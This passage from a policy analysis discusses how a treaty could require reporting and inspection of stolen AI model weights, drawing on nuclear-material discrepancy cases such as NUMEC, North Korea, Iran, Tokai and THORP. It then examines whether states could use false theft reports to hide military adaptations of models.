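- within 16 days under California's, and then only if somebody had been hurt

The 48-hour limit in the sketch allows one day for the company to report and one for the state, so most governments that joined would need a new domestic law. A one-day limit for companies is not extreme, since an American company that loses plutonium must report the loss within one hour.

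If a reporting deadline starts when a company suspects a theft or leak, the company has a reason not to look for one. Anthropic took about seven months to find the fourth incident in its review, even though it was not trying to avoid finding it. That incident involved no weights. A treaty should therefore require companies to compare their copies and access records with the register at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months. Deliberately skipping a comparison would then be a violation in itself.

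### What the report contains, and who may read it

The first notice could be one page. It would identify the entry in the register, describe what may be missing, give the last date the company was confident the weights were secure, and state how sure the government is that a theft occurred. It would also say whether the thief took the decryption keys, because the theft of an encrypted file without its key may be no loss.

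The full report would add how the weights probably got out, which people and accounts had access, any suspects, and what the company has done since. It should also include a way to recognise modified copies of the model found elsewhere, because the hash in the register cannot identify them.

A collection of such reports would be a guide to breaking into the world's leading AI companies, so attackers would target the agency's computers. The safest arrangement is for the state to send the agency only a summary and keep the technical evidence at the site, where inspectors can read it. The agency could hold a hash of the evidence from the first day so that inspectors could detect any later tampering.

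The IAEA's confidentiality rules are too strict for this purpose, because they would normally prevent its safeguards staff from warning a neighbouring state about stolen plutonium. New York's more flexible law exempts incident reports from public-records requests but lets the office that receives them share them with other government bodies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. An agency could similarly send all parties a brief warning that named the model and described what it can do, but left out how the thief got in.

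### Inspection after a report

A government's report is only a claim unless someone can check it. To do that, inspectors would need at least to count the remaining copies, compare them with the register, read the access logs and interview the people who ran the system. They would not need to see the weights themselves.

The nuclear procedure, in which the IAEA needs the state's consent for extra access, is too slow for stolen weights. Unlike plutonium, a log may no longer exist after a two-month dispute. The sketch therefore gives inspectors automatic access to the preserved evidence once a state reports, and leaves any dispute until afterwards.

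Governments would resist this because the inspectors would be foreign nationals examining the internal systems of a company that the inspectors' own countries would like to copy, perhaps days after a theft. A weaker version might be easier to accept. Inspectors would come at once to seal the logs and machines, and the two sides would then negotiate over who may read them. Sealing would preserve the evidence during the negotiations, but a state could still alter the logs before it reported the theft, so the agency should already hold regular hashes of them.

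### Help from other states

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material obliges governments to help recover stolen material and return it. Stolen weights are copies, so there is nothing to return, and recovering them means deleting every copy but the owner's. No one can be certain of having found them all.

Other governments have more limited options. They can order hosting companies to take the files down, preserve the records of cloud accounts that the thief used, and check whether anyone is running the model in a large data centre. The convention's duty to inform states that "appear to be concerned" would fit poorly because a copy can reach any country in minutes, so the agency should warn every party.

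Clause 7 also forbids states from using any stolen weights they find. Without that rule, a government that came across a rival's stolen model could keep it, adapt it and truthfully deny having stolen it. The duty to report found weights follows the same reasoning as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which includes a duty to report discovered training runs.

### Who answers for later uses of the model?

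If reporting a theft ended a state's responsibility for the model, any state could easily escape the agreement by filing a report. But if the state remained responsible for everything a thief did with the model, an honest government would be punished for reporting, possibly for years.

Under the sketch, a state stays fully answerable for what its own armed forces, agencies and contractors do with a model it has reported stolen, however they came to have it. The report is therefore no defence if a model resembling the stolen one later appears in the state's own military systems. The state is not answerable for the thief's actions if it met the agreed security standard and reported the theft on time. The model's entry stays in the register with a note of the loss, and the agency continues to inspect the declared copies.

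Moran's bill would treat companies similarly. A court or regulator could not normally use a report against the developer that filed it, and no government could use it as the basis for regulating that developer. But the developer would remain liable for the underlying conduct if somebody could prove it from independent evidence. Under a treaty, the agency should likewise not penalise a state for the contents of an honest report, but should remain free to act on anything inspectors find themselves.

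### Would governments report honestly?

Consider a government that has just learned of a theft and thinks that it could keep the matter quiet. It has a reason to report if:

chance of exposure × cost of being exposed > cost of reporting

If the government estimates a one-in-five chance of exposure, it has an incentive to report only if being caught would hurt it more than five times as much as reporting. Company fines show how hard this can be to achieve. New York's maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million. It applies to developers with revenues above $500 million, so it can never exceed 0.2% of revenue. At a one-in-five chance of exposure, the expected fine is $200,000, far less than a company would lose from the damage to its reputation if a theft became public. Moran's bill would allow fines of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. Six months of silence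 could then lead to a fine of about $360 million, or an expected fine of $72 million at the same odds.

No agency could fine a major power like this, so a treaty would have to make exposure more likely and reporting less damaging. Exposure becomes more likely if other states must report stolen weights they find, and if employees can speak up safely. The EU's Code says one sign of a healthy company is that it doesn't retaliate against staff who take information about serious risks to the authorities. Moran's protections and his rule on near misses would both make reporting less damaging. If every leading company regularly reported near misses, one more report would attract less attention.

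A government that stays silent about a theft would probably do so mainly to avoid blame. A treaty can bar the agency from punishing an honest report, but newspapers, opposition parties and allies could still ask how the theft happened. A binding duty should bring in more reports than the IAEA's voluntary database does, but full compliance is unlikely.

Reporting could also expose a security weakness before the company has fixed it. The thief already knows about the weakness, so the risk is that other thieves learn of it, and leaving the technical details out of the first notice removes most of that risk. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of the July 2026 break-in, which suggests that companies can describe a serious failure without making themselves easy to attack. The case is weaker evidence about stolen weights, though, because Hugging Face, as the victim, had its own reasons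 to disclose the break-in, and neither company reported losing the weights of a leading model.

Police and intelligence services also worry that a report may tip off the thief. They sometimes prefer to watch an intruder quietly to learn who it is and where the files are going. To allow for this, the agency could receive the notice on time but delay its warning to other states, perhaps for two weeks at most. That works against criminals, but if the suspect is another treaty member's intelligence service, the agency may employ that country's nationals, and the victim has good reason to fear a leak. The treaty could restrict these notices to a few named officials and exclude anyone from the suspected state, but a government with a live operation to protect might still report late and accept the consequences.

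Once somebody has posted the weights online, a report does little to contain them. Inspectors would still need the leak recorded in the register, because anyone may then have a copy, and they could no longer treat a copy found in another country as evidence that the country stole it. Defenders would also learn from the report which model attackers might be using without its filters.

A spy agency that steals a model has a strong reason not to post it publicly, since its advantage comes from having a model that others lack. A report matters more in that case, because other governments would otherwise not know about the theft.

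## Have nuclear losses ever hidden a diversion?

A reported loss has hidden a diversion at least once, though the amount was tiny. In 2003 Iran told inspectors that some missing uranium gas had leaked from its containers, when it had in fact used the gas to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. There is no proven case of a state inventing a theft.

| Case | Amount in doubt | Holder's explanation | Position in December 2026 |
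|---|---|---|---|
| NUMEC, United States, 1965 | 178 kg of uranium-235 | Losses in processing | Disputed |
| North Korea, 1992 | Plutonium, amount unknown | One small separation in 1990 | Explanation false, amount never settled |
| Iran, uranium gas, 2003 | 1.9 kg | A leak | Explanation false |
| Iran, uranium metal | Part of an old stock | Denies any undeclared programme | IAEA suspects undeclared use |
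| Iran, since June 2025 | 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% | Cannot report while under threat | Open |
| Tokai fuel plant, Japan, 1994 | 69 kg of plutonium | Stuck in equipment | Largely confirmed |
| THORP, Britain, 2005 | 190 kg of plutonium | A leak | Confirmed |

### NUMEC and the missing uranium at Apollo

In early 1965, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, took an inventory at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The plant's operator, the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), leased highly enriched uranium from the government. *The NUMEC Affair*, Mattson's introduction to declassified documents on the case, reports that the AEC put the shortage since the plant opened at 178 kg of uranium-235. Known kinds of processing loss could explain about 84 kg, which left 93.8 kg, nearly four significant quantities, unexplained.

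NUMEC blamed further processing losses. Its president, Zalman Shapiro, told the AEC's commissioners that work on Navy fuel had produced waste, and that in earlier years the company had paid up to $1 million for lost material. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium this time too but continued to dispute the AEC's calculation.

Some American officials came to suspect that the uranium had gone to Israel for its secret weapons programme. Shapiro had frequent contact with Israeli officials, and NUMEC had a joint venture with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. The US AEC could not easily test this suspicion because it relied on companies' own export records. In February 1966, its staff told the commissioners that the accounting system was based on an assumption of honesty and might not reveal a deliberate diversion. The staff advised the AEC to tell Congress that it had no evidence of diversion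 but could not rule one out.

The government then made little effort to find out. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Congress that an FBI inquiry was not warranted. The FBI interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, but did not ask about the uranium.

The best evidence for a transfer was found outside the Pennsylvania plant, and residue left in the plant's pipes cannot explain it. Around 1968 the CIA reportedly collected samples near Dimona, the site of Israel's reactor, that contained uranium enriched to 97.7%. According to Mattson, only the US government's plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, made uranium that highly enriched, and all of it went into naval fuel of the kind NUMEC processed.

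But the CIA has not released its records of the samples, so the public evidence is second-hand, from Seaborg's diary and from accounts by officials whom the CIA briefed. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that government investigators acknowledged finding no meaningful correlation between the samples and NUMEC's uranium, which Mattson disputes. Even a confirmed match to Portsmouth would not by itself rule out another company that handled naval fuel. An earlier resemblance had misled American officials, who at first suspected China because debris from its 1964 nuclear test was similar to the missing uranium.

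Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, nonetheless argues that theft is beyond reasonable doubt in a chapter of Sokolski's collection *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing*. He points to a September 1968 visit by four Israelis, three of whom gave false affiliations. One was Rafael Eitan, a senior intelligence officer who introduced himself as a chemist. The visit is suspicious, but it took place three years after the AEC found the shortage.

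A former employee told the FBI in 1980 that in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like uranium containers onto a truck, with papers showing that the containers were bound for Israel. But he came forward 15 years after the event, and a later owner of the plant had fired him.

Gilinsky also compares loss rates. The plant lost more than 2% of the highly enriched uranium it handled up to 1968, and less than 0.2% in the following ten years, mostly under new owners. The difference may be smaller, because a congressional audit in 1967 put the losses at 1.2% of receipts, and the totals in Gilinsky's chapter do not fully add up. He gives 269 kg lost up to 1968, 76 kg afterwards, and 463 kg overall before recoveries, which leaves 118 kg unassigned to either period. If all of it went missing after 1968, the later loss rate would be about 0.5%, still well below the earlier one.

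A high loss rate can also have an innocent cause. On one contract for a nuclear rocket, NUMEC lost 61 kg of uranium, 6% of the amount supplied. A new and difficult process might waste that much, but a thief would also prefer to steal from the job with the worst records.

A later owner, which began dismantling the plant in 1978, recovered 95 kg of uranium-235 from the equipment and structures and estimated that another 31 kg remained in the concrete. Hersh took this to be the missing uranium. Gilinsky replies that 337 kg is still unaccounted for after subtracting both amounts, and that the AEC may already have counted some of the recovered uranium as a normal loss. The recovery shows that the building could hold as much uranium as had gone missing by 1965, but nobody can tell what year a given kilogram got stuck there.

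No investigation has settled the matter. According to Gilinsky and Mattson in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the CIA told a group at the NRC in 1976 that it believed the uranium had ended up in Israel. President Carter's national security staff found the CIA's case "persuasive, though not conclusive", according to MuckRock's *NUMEC/Apollo Affair NRC*. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) that a secret congressional review from 1978 only made the case more mysterious. The Justice Department never prosecuted Shapiro, who died in 2016. Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago*, raises the possibility that the uranium is in the company's old waste dump nearby.

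A diversion from NUMEC seems more likely than not, mainly because of the uranium at Dimona, which is also the evidence outsiders are least able to check. If there was a diversion, the company recorded a theft as an ordinary processing loss, which is the opposite of reporting a theft that didn't happen.

### North Korea's plutonium, 1992

North Korea's nuclear accounts showed no missing material. In 1992 it gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, which said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. The question was whether it had separated more and kept it.

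Inspectors could test this because plutonium carries a kind of clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock restarts at zero each time. An analyst who measures both can calculate how long ago the separation took place:

years since separation = 14.3 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241) ÷ ln 2

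A ratio of 0.05 means about one year since separation, 0.10 about two years and 0.16 about three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in one operation, every sample should have given roughly the same date. The IAEA's samples instead indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A second test compared the plutonium with the waste. Both should contain the same mix of plutonium isotopes if they came from the same batch of fuel, but the mixes did not match. North Korea must have had plutonium, waste or both that it had not declared.

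The samples proved the declaration false within months, but they could not show how much plutonium had been left out. The IAEA wanted to examine two waste sites to find out. North Korea refused, and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the IAEA insisted. The IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement in 1993 and reported it to the UN Security Council. According to Gilinsky, the United States offered a deal in 1994 that postponed the disputed inspections more or less indefinitely in exchange for North Korea staying in the treaty. The deal later collapsed, and inspectors never established how much plutonium had been left out.

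### Iran's missing gas and metal

In 1991 Iran imported 1,800 kg of natural uranium compounds without declaring them. The IAEA (2003) found that Iran was storing them at the undeclared Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. Two discrepancies arose from this stock.

The first concerned uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges. Some of it was missing, and Iran claimed that it had evaporated or leaked from its containers, as Arms Control Today reported at the time. This was hard to disprove from the accounts, because the missing 1.9 kg was about 0.2% of the 1,000 kg Iran had imported, and 0.2% is also the normal measurement error at an enrichment plant.

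Inspectors examined the cylinders and took samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had built and tested centrifuges. Iran had said that it used no nuclear material there, and it had delayed the sampling for months while it renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of both highly enriched and low-enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report. Iran then admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the workshop. Iran Watch's *Kalaye Electric* dates the tests to between 1999 and 2002.

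The particles showed that Iran's account of the workshop was wrong, and Iran had to produce a new one. But they did not prove everything they seemed to suggest. Iran said the highly enriched uranium had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and later analysis largely supported this.

Iran's false explanation for its missing uranium gas is the closest known precedent for a false theft report. Iran secretly used material it had declared or should have declared, then blamed an accident for the shortfall to hide what it had done. The amount was too small for a bomb, since the gas contained natural uranium, for which the IAEA's significant quantity is ten tonnes.

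The second discrepancy is harder to judge. Iran told the IAEA that it had turned most of the stock's 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride into uranium metal at the laboratory. Uranium metal can have civilian uses, but a bomb's core is also metal. When Iran later sent leftover metal and waste to be dissolved, which allows a more accurate measurement, the IAEA found less uranium than Iran had declared.

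Iran denies having had any undeclared nuclear programme, but it has not been able to satisfy the IAEA about where the rest of the metal went. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the IAEA's comprehensive assessment of May 2025 links the uranium missing from the laboratory to an undeclared programme. The link is an inference from several kinds of evidence and doesn't trace the missing metal to a particular device.

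In reply to the same assessment, the Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* (2025) suggests "sabotage and/or malicious act" as the cause of uranium traces that inspectors had found elsewhere. A claim that saboteurs planted uranium is as convenient for a state as a claim that thieves took it, because both blame an unnamed culprit for evidence against the state. Inspectors can do little with either claim unless the state lets them see the evidence behind it.

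### The 440.9 kg that nobody has verified since June 2025

The most important current case involves much more dangerous material. When Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% uranium-235. Weapons designers typically want about 90%, and going from 60% to 90% takes relatively little further work. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

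Measurement error is hardly an issue here. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock, so only 8 kg was estimated. Inspectors knew very well what Iran had just before the war, but they have not been able to see any of it since.

Iran gave an early hint about the stock on the first day of the bombing, when its foreign minister wrote that Iran would "adopt special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA (2025) replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded site. Iran has declared no transfer and has not said what happened to the stock.

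The IAEA has asked repeatedly for the special report that a state owes when it may have lost material:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | A new Iranian law suspends cooperation. The IAEA proposes a special report on the enriched uranium. |
| 30 July 2025 | The IAEA points out that its monthly check of highly enriched uranium is overdue. |
| 9 September 2025 | In Cairo, Iran agrees to report on the bombed sites "at the earliest possible time". |
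| 6 October and 7 November 2025 | The IAEA reminds Iran twice, the second time citing its duty to report "without delay". |
| 11 November 2025 | Iran replies that cooperation depends on its Supreme National Security Council. |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board adopts a resolution on Iran, and Iran declares the Cairo agreement terminated. |
| 29 January 2026 | The IAEA warns that without reports and access it cannot conclude that there has been no diversion. |
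| 2 February 2026 | Iran answers that normal safeguards are "legally untenable and materially impracticable". |

Iran has given several reasons. Its ambassador told the Board in November 2025 that there was no precedent to follow, because nobody had attacked safeguarded plants containing nuclear material before, and that safety at the damaged sites came first (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). In February 2026 Iran added that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its essential security. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked again.

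The security argument has some force, because an honest special report would give the uranium's location, which two governments want to know and might bomb. But it does not fully explain the lack of information. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not touch, and by June 2026 it had received no recent information about any of them except the power station at Bushehr (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)).

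Without access, the IAEA has relied on commercial satellite images. In February 2026, the images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. In such images, crews clearing rubble would look much like crews removing uranium. When the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack.

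The IAEA's report of November 2026 did not resolve the matter. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran refuses to discuss letting inspectors return while President Trump threatens further attacks. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and wants assurances that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. Iran says it is firmly committed to resuming safeguards when conditions allow. The IAEA calls the lack of information a proliferation concern that needs correcting "with the utmost urgency", and suggests gradual steps.

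In the same report, the IAEA expressed growing concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is inside the tunnel network, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If so, part of the missing stock could be close to working centrifuges, though nobody outside Iran can confirm this.

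Neither side changed its position after the report. An Iranian spokesman said on 15 November that cooperation would not improve while the situation persisted. He also complained that the IAEA had not named "military aggression" as the main cause (Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026)). Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)).

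The uranium may be under rubble, in a safer store or diverted for use in a weapon, and the public evidence fits all three. Iran has not claimed that anyone stole it. The long gap would make a claim of theft, or of partial destruction by bombing, much harder to check. About 42 kg of this uranium contains one significant quantity, so Iran could hide the diversion of enough for a bomb by reporting less than a tenth of the stock as destroyed in the war. Inspectors would then have to search collapsed tunnels for traces of gas that might have dispersed more than a year earlier.

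### Plutonium stuck in the equipment at Tokai

Large discrepancies can also have innocent causes. By 1994, six years after it opened, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had built up a MUF of about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities.

The operator, a state-owned company called PNC, said the plutonium was still inside. Powder had stuck to the surfaces of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. PNC and American experts had built an instrument to measure the powder in place, but Lyman puts its overall uncertainty at about 15%. That is about 10 kg on a reading of 69 kg, so a bomb's worth could still have been missing even if the instrument measured the full amount.

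The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and take the powder out for proper analysis. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American pressure group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

PNC's explanation was therefore mostly right. A remainder of just under 10 kg could still exceed one significant quantity, but there was no sign of a diversion, and the plant had accounted for nearly all the material it was supposed to contain.

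A discrepancy at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant was less fully explained. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the incoming spent fuel should have contained. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained.

Lyman doubted that anyone could know the figures for waste so precisely. His doubt is fair, but the "missing" plutonium may never have existed. The original gap was nearly 3% of the plutonium the plant had processed, and calculations of the plutonium in spent fuel can be off by 5–10%. Inspectors can't confirm an error in an old calculation by recovering and weighing material, as they can with powder left in a glovebox.

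### The leak at THORP

The 2005 leak at THORP, the reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, involved more plutonium than the case at the Tokai fuel plant and was resolved much faster. A broken pipe spilled 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The pipe fed one of the tanks where the operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), measured incoming material for its accounts.

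Several safety indicators were faulty, and the first warning came from the safeguards staff. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, they noticed an abnormal difference between the plutonium the fuel should have contained and the amount BNFL had measured. At that point, theft could also have explained the difference. BNFL confirmed the leak about a month later, when a camera showed liquid on the floor of a sealed concrete cell.

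The liquid then showed that the material had leaked rather than been stolen. It lay next to a visibly broken pipe in a place nobody could enter, and its plutonium weighed about 1% as much as its uranium, which is typical of spent fuel. A thief who had taken 190 kg could hardly have left a convincing substitute. BNFL recovered the liquid later that year.

BNFL's own review later said that the plant's accounting systems were not designed to track material in anything close to real time.

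### What settled the cases, and what did not

The most useful evidence in these cases was physical evidence that the holder could not change. North Korea could choose which plutonium to declare but could not alter the americium in it, and Iran renovated a workshop without getting rid of the dust. Such traces are much better at proving an account false than at measuring how much material is missing, as North Korea's unresolved case shows.

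Investigators also need records to compare traces with. The Dimona samples are informative only because government records identify the one plant that made uranium enriched to 97.7%. Records are most useful when they do not come from the suspect. In 1965 the AEC had to ask NUMEC what it had exported, whereas the IAEA has its own measurements of nearly all of Iran's uranium stock and could quickly recognise a large shortfall if its inspectors gained access.

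Losses are easier to explain when investigators get access quickly. BNFL could look inside its own cell within a month of the warning. At the Tokai fuel plant, this took more than two years after the dispute became public. The NUMEC investigators began serious questioning so late that witnesses were describing events from 15 years earlier. Officials must also want to find the answer. The AEC feared embarrassment, and in 1994 the United States gave priority to keeping North Korea in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

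A refusal does not prove that there is something to hide, though. North Korea refused access and was hiding something, but PNC also refused and was telling the truth about nearly all of its plutonium. PNC had a financial reason to refuse, since opening its gloveboxes would cost $100 million. A government that keeps inspectors away from a hacked AI company might likewise be protecting a secret military project, or only the company's trade secrets.

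The two innocent cases that ended well were resolved because the missing material was found. A government that says thieves took its plutonium can't clear itself this way unless someone catches the thieves. A government that reports stolen model weights would find it even harder to clear itself, because it still has the original files whether or not the theft happened.

These cases are also a biased sample. Investigators know about Iran's invented leak because Iran got caught. If a state had passed off a diversion as a loss, its records would just show slightly poor accounting, so the lack of a proven false theft report is only modestly reassuring. There may also be no proven case because states have little reason to falsely report a theft of plutonium, since admitting to the loss of a bomb's worth would bring inspectors and alarm their neighbours.

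## Could a false theft report hide a secret military adaptation?

A state that diverts plutonium can blame thieves for the missing material. Secretly copying a declared model leaves nothing missing, but the state may later have to explain evidence of the copy. It could give that explanation in advance by filing a *false theft report*, blaming an outside thief for a copy that the state made or used itself.

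Suppose a treaty bans military adaptation, but a defence ministry secretly takes a copy of a declared model from a company in its own country and trains the copy for military use. An anomaly at the company, such as unexplained outbound data, could expose the ministry. So could the military system itself, if somebody obtains it and finds that it descends from the declared model.

### Testing the argument

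A false theft report can hide a secret military adaptation only if the state can adapt the model unnoticed and expects somebody to find a trace of the adaptation later. A theft must also be a possible explanation for that trace, and the agency must be unable to rule the theft out.

Adapting the model is easy, since the example in the first section took less than seven hours. The adapted model may not look military. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with two Soviet missiles that had identical first stages. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by their neutron readings, but a model's files give off no such signal.

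It is more doubtful that the state would expect anyone to find a trace of the adaptation. A state that thinks nobody will find one should keep quiet, because a theft report draws attention to the model it copied. A false report appeals only to a state that thinks discovery is fairly likely and still wants to go ahead with the adaptation.

A theft accounts well for strange traffic at the company, but not for a descendant of the model in the state's own army, because it explains only how an outsider got the files. The state would need a second story, such as that its army had found the stolen files online. Even then, using them would violate the treaty sketched earlier.

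A false theft report is more useful if the military system turns up in somebody else's hands, for example with an allied militia or on a server used in an attack that nobody can attribute. The state that held the model would otherwise be the obvious suspect, but a recorded theft makes the thief and the thief's customers suspects too.

The agency would then struggle to show that no theft took place. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how governments have used real technical uncertainty for political ends. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but the ban's opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. A state accused of copying a model could similarly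 argue that any remaining possibility of theft clears it. Other governments do not have to accept that standard, just as the IAEA's Board does not have to accept it for missing plutonium.

### When the state makes the claim

| Time of the report | What the claim buys | What it costs | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anybody finds anything | An explanation for any later trace | An inspection that nobody had asked for | Fairly high |
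| After an anomaly at the company | An explanation for that anomaly | Questions about why nobody noticed sooner | Moderate, if the records fit |
| After somebody finds a military version | Some doubt about who made it | Probably a missed reporting deadline | Low |
| After a real theft | Genuine evidence of a thief | About the same as an honest report | High |

An early report is credible because the treaty calls for honest victims to report early. But a false early report is also the kind of lie that has the most drawbacks for the state. Inspectors arrive while the evidence of the ministry's own copying is still fresh, and the state has to describe in detail a theft that never happened. It also tells its rivals that one of its leading companies has poor security. A state would probably accept these drawbacks only if it were almost certain that a trace would emerge, perhaps because it planned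 to use the adapted model where others could study it.

It is more tempting for a state to wait until inspectors find an anomaly before making a false report. The inspectors are already asking questions by then, so the report brings little extra scrutiny, and the state takes the risk of lying only if it needs to. Iran did this when it falsely claimed that uranium had leaked.

A late report does not prove that a state is lying, because real victims can be slow to notice a theft. But if the treaty required regular comparisons with the register, as suggested earlier, a state that claimed an old theft would have to explain why those comparisons had not detected it.

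A claim of theft is close to worthless once somebody has identified a military version of the model. The state must say either that it knew of the theft and broke its duty to report it, or that it learned of the theft only when it was accused. Neither answer helps if the system is in the state's own army, though the claim may still give allies a reason to delay judgement if ownership of the system is disputed.

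A real theft is the hardest case for the agency because the intruder's traces are genuine and an honest investigation will confirm them. But a confirmed theft does not clear the state, since the ministry may also have made its own copy before or after the theft. Inspectors would have to account for each unexplained copy and transfer separately rather than attribute them all to the thief. The state cannot choose when thieves will strike, which limits how often this can happen, but it could still benefit from leaving the company's security weak.

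### Easier ways to get a military model

A state would have little reason to invent a theft if it could get a suitable model another way. The simplest way would be a military exemption in the treaty, like the one nuclear safeguards have for submarine fuel, which would let the ministry take its copy openly. Companies already supply armed forces openly. Help Net Security lists the contractor Anduril's partnership with OpenAI, Palantir's with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin's with Meta. Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US government agencies use its models, according to RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore. An exemption would remove most of the motive for false theft reports, but it would also allow much of the activity the treaty was meant to limit.

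A ministry could also train its own model from scratch. That model would not descend from declared weights, so the ministry would have no resemblance to explain. But the original training run described in the first section would need about 3,800 processors for three months, and compute accounting is best at detecting large secret training runs.

Another option is distillation, which needs only a model's answers. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reviews more than 80 papers and patents and reports that Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes an example from the review, in which a military intelligence and cyber unit did not want to handle classified information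 with a foreign model directly. It had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code instead, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The finished system could run entirely inside military networks.

Distilled models are usually weaker than their source, but they may still be good enough for a narrow military task. An AI executive quoted in that article describes distillation as transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper system under local control.

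### ChatBIT and openly available weights

The best-known military adaptation of a commercial model started from weights that were already in circulation. In 2024, six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military intelligence chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that the developers used only 100,000 military dialogue records and hoped to extend the system to strategic planning and command decisions. The paper did not indicate whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

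Meta's licence prohibited military use, and a Meta director called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised. The company could do little about it because the files were public.

It is unclear which version of Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) also mentions Llama 2 but gives a training corpus of one trillion tokens, which fits the first version. The first version was the one that leaked, so ChatBIT may have started from leaked weights, although its developers named their base model in print.

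Experts disagreed about how much ChatBIT mattered. Cheung notes that it beat Vicuna-13B, another small Llama-based model, on military questions, and argues that such work is improving China's defence capabilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, since adapting a model takes far less data than training one from scratch. But Vicuna-13B is easy to beat, and the published evidence does not show that ChatBIT was militarily important.

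It does show how small an adaptation can be. If each record had 500 tokens, one pass through all the records would take about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations for a 13-billion-parameter model. A single processor of the kind described in the first section could finish in under three hours.

Later Chinese military projects have turned to Chinese open-weight models. A May 2026 request for comments named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models that had to run on an internal military network without internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A July notice sought DeepSeek for a cyber training range and called for it to support "intelligent attack". These are purchasing records, and the congressional investigators who collected them identified no live operation that used DeepSeek.

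A false theft report would therefore appeal mainly to a state that wants a closed model clearly better than anything it can download. That advantage may not last long. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Only five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. The committee chairmen who wrote the report want restrictions on Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress those models' capabilities. If they are right about hacking, a state could often get what it wanted by waiting a few months, though a ministry that expected a war might not want to wait.

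### What inspection games add

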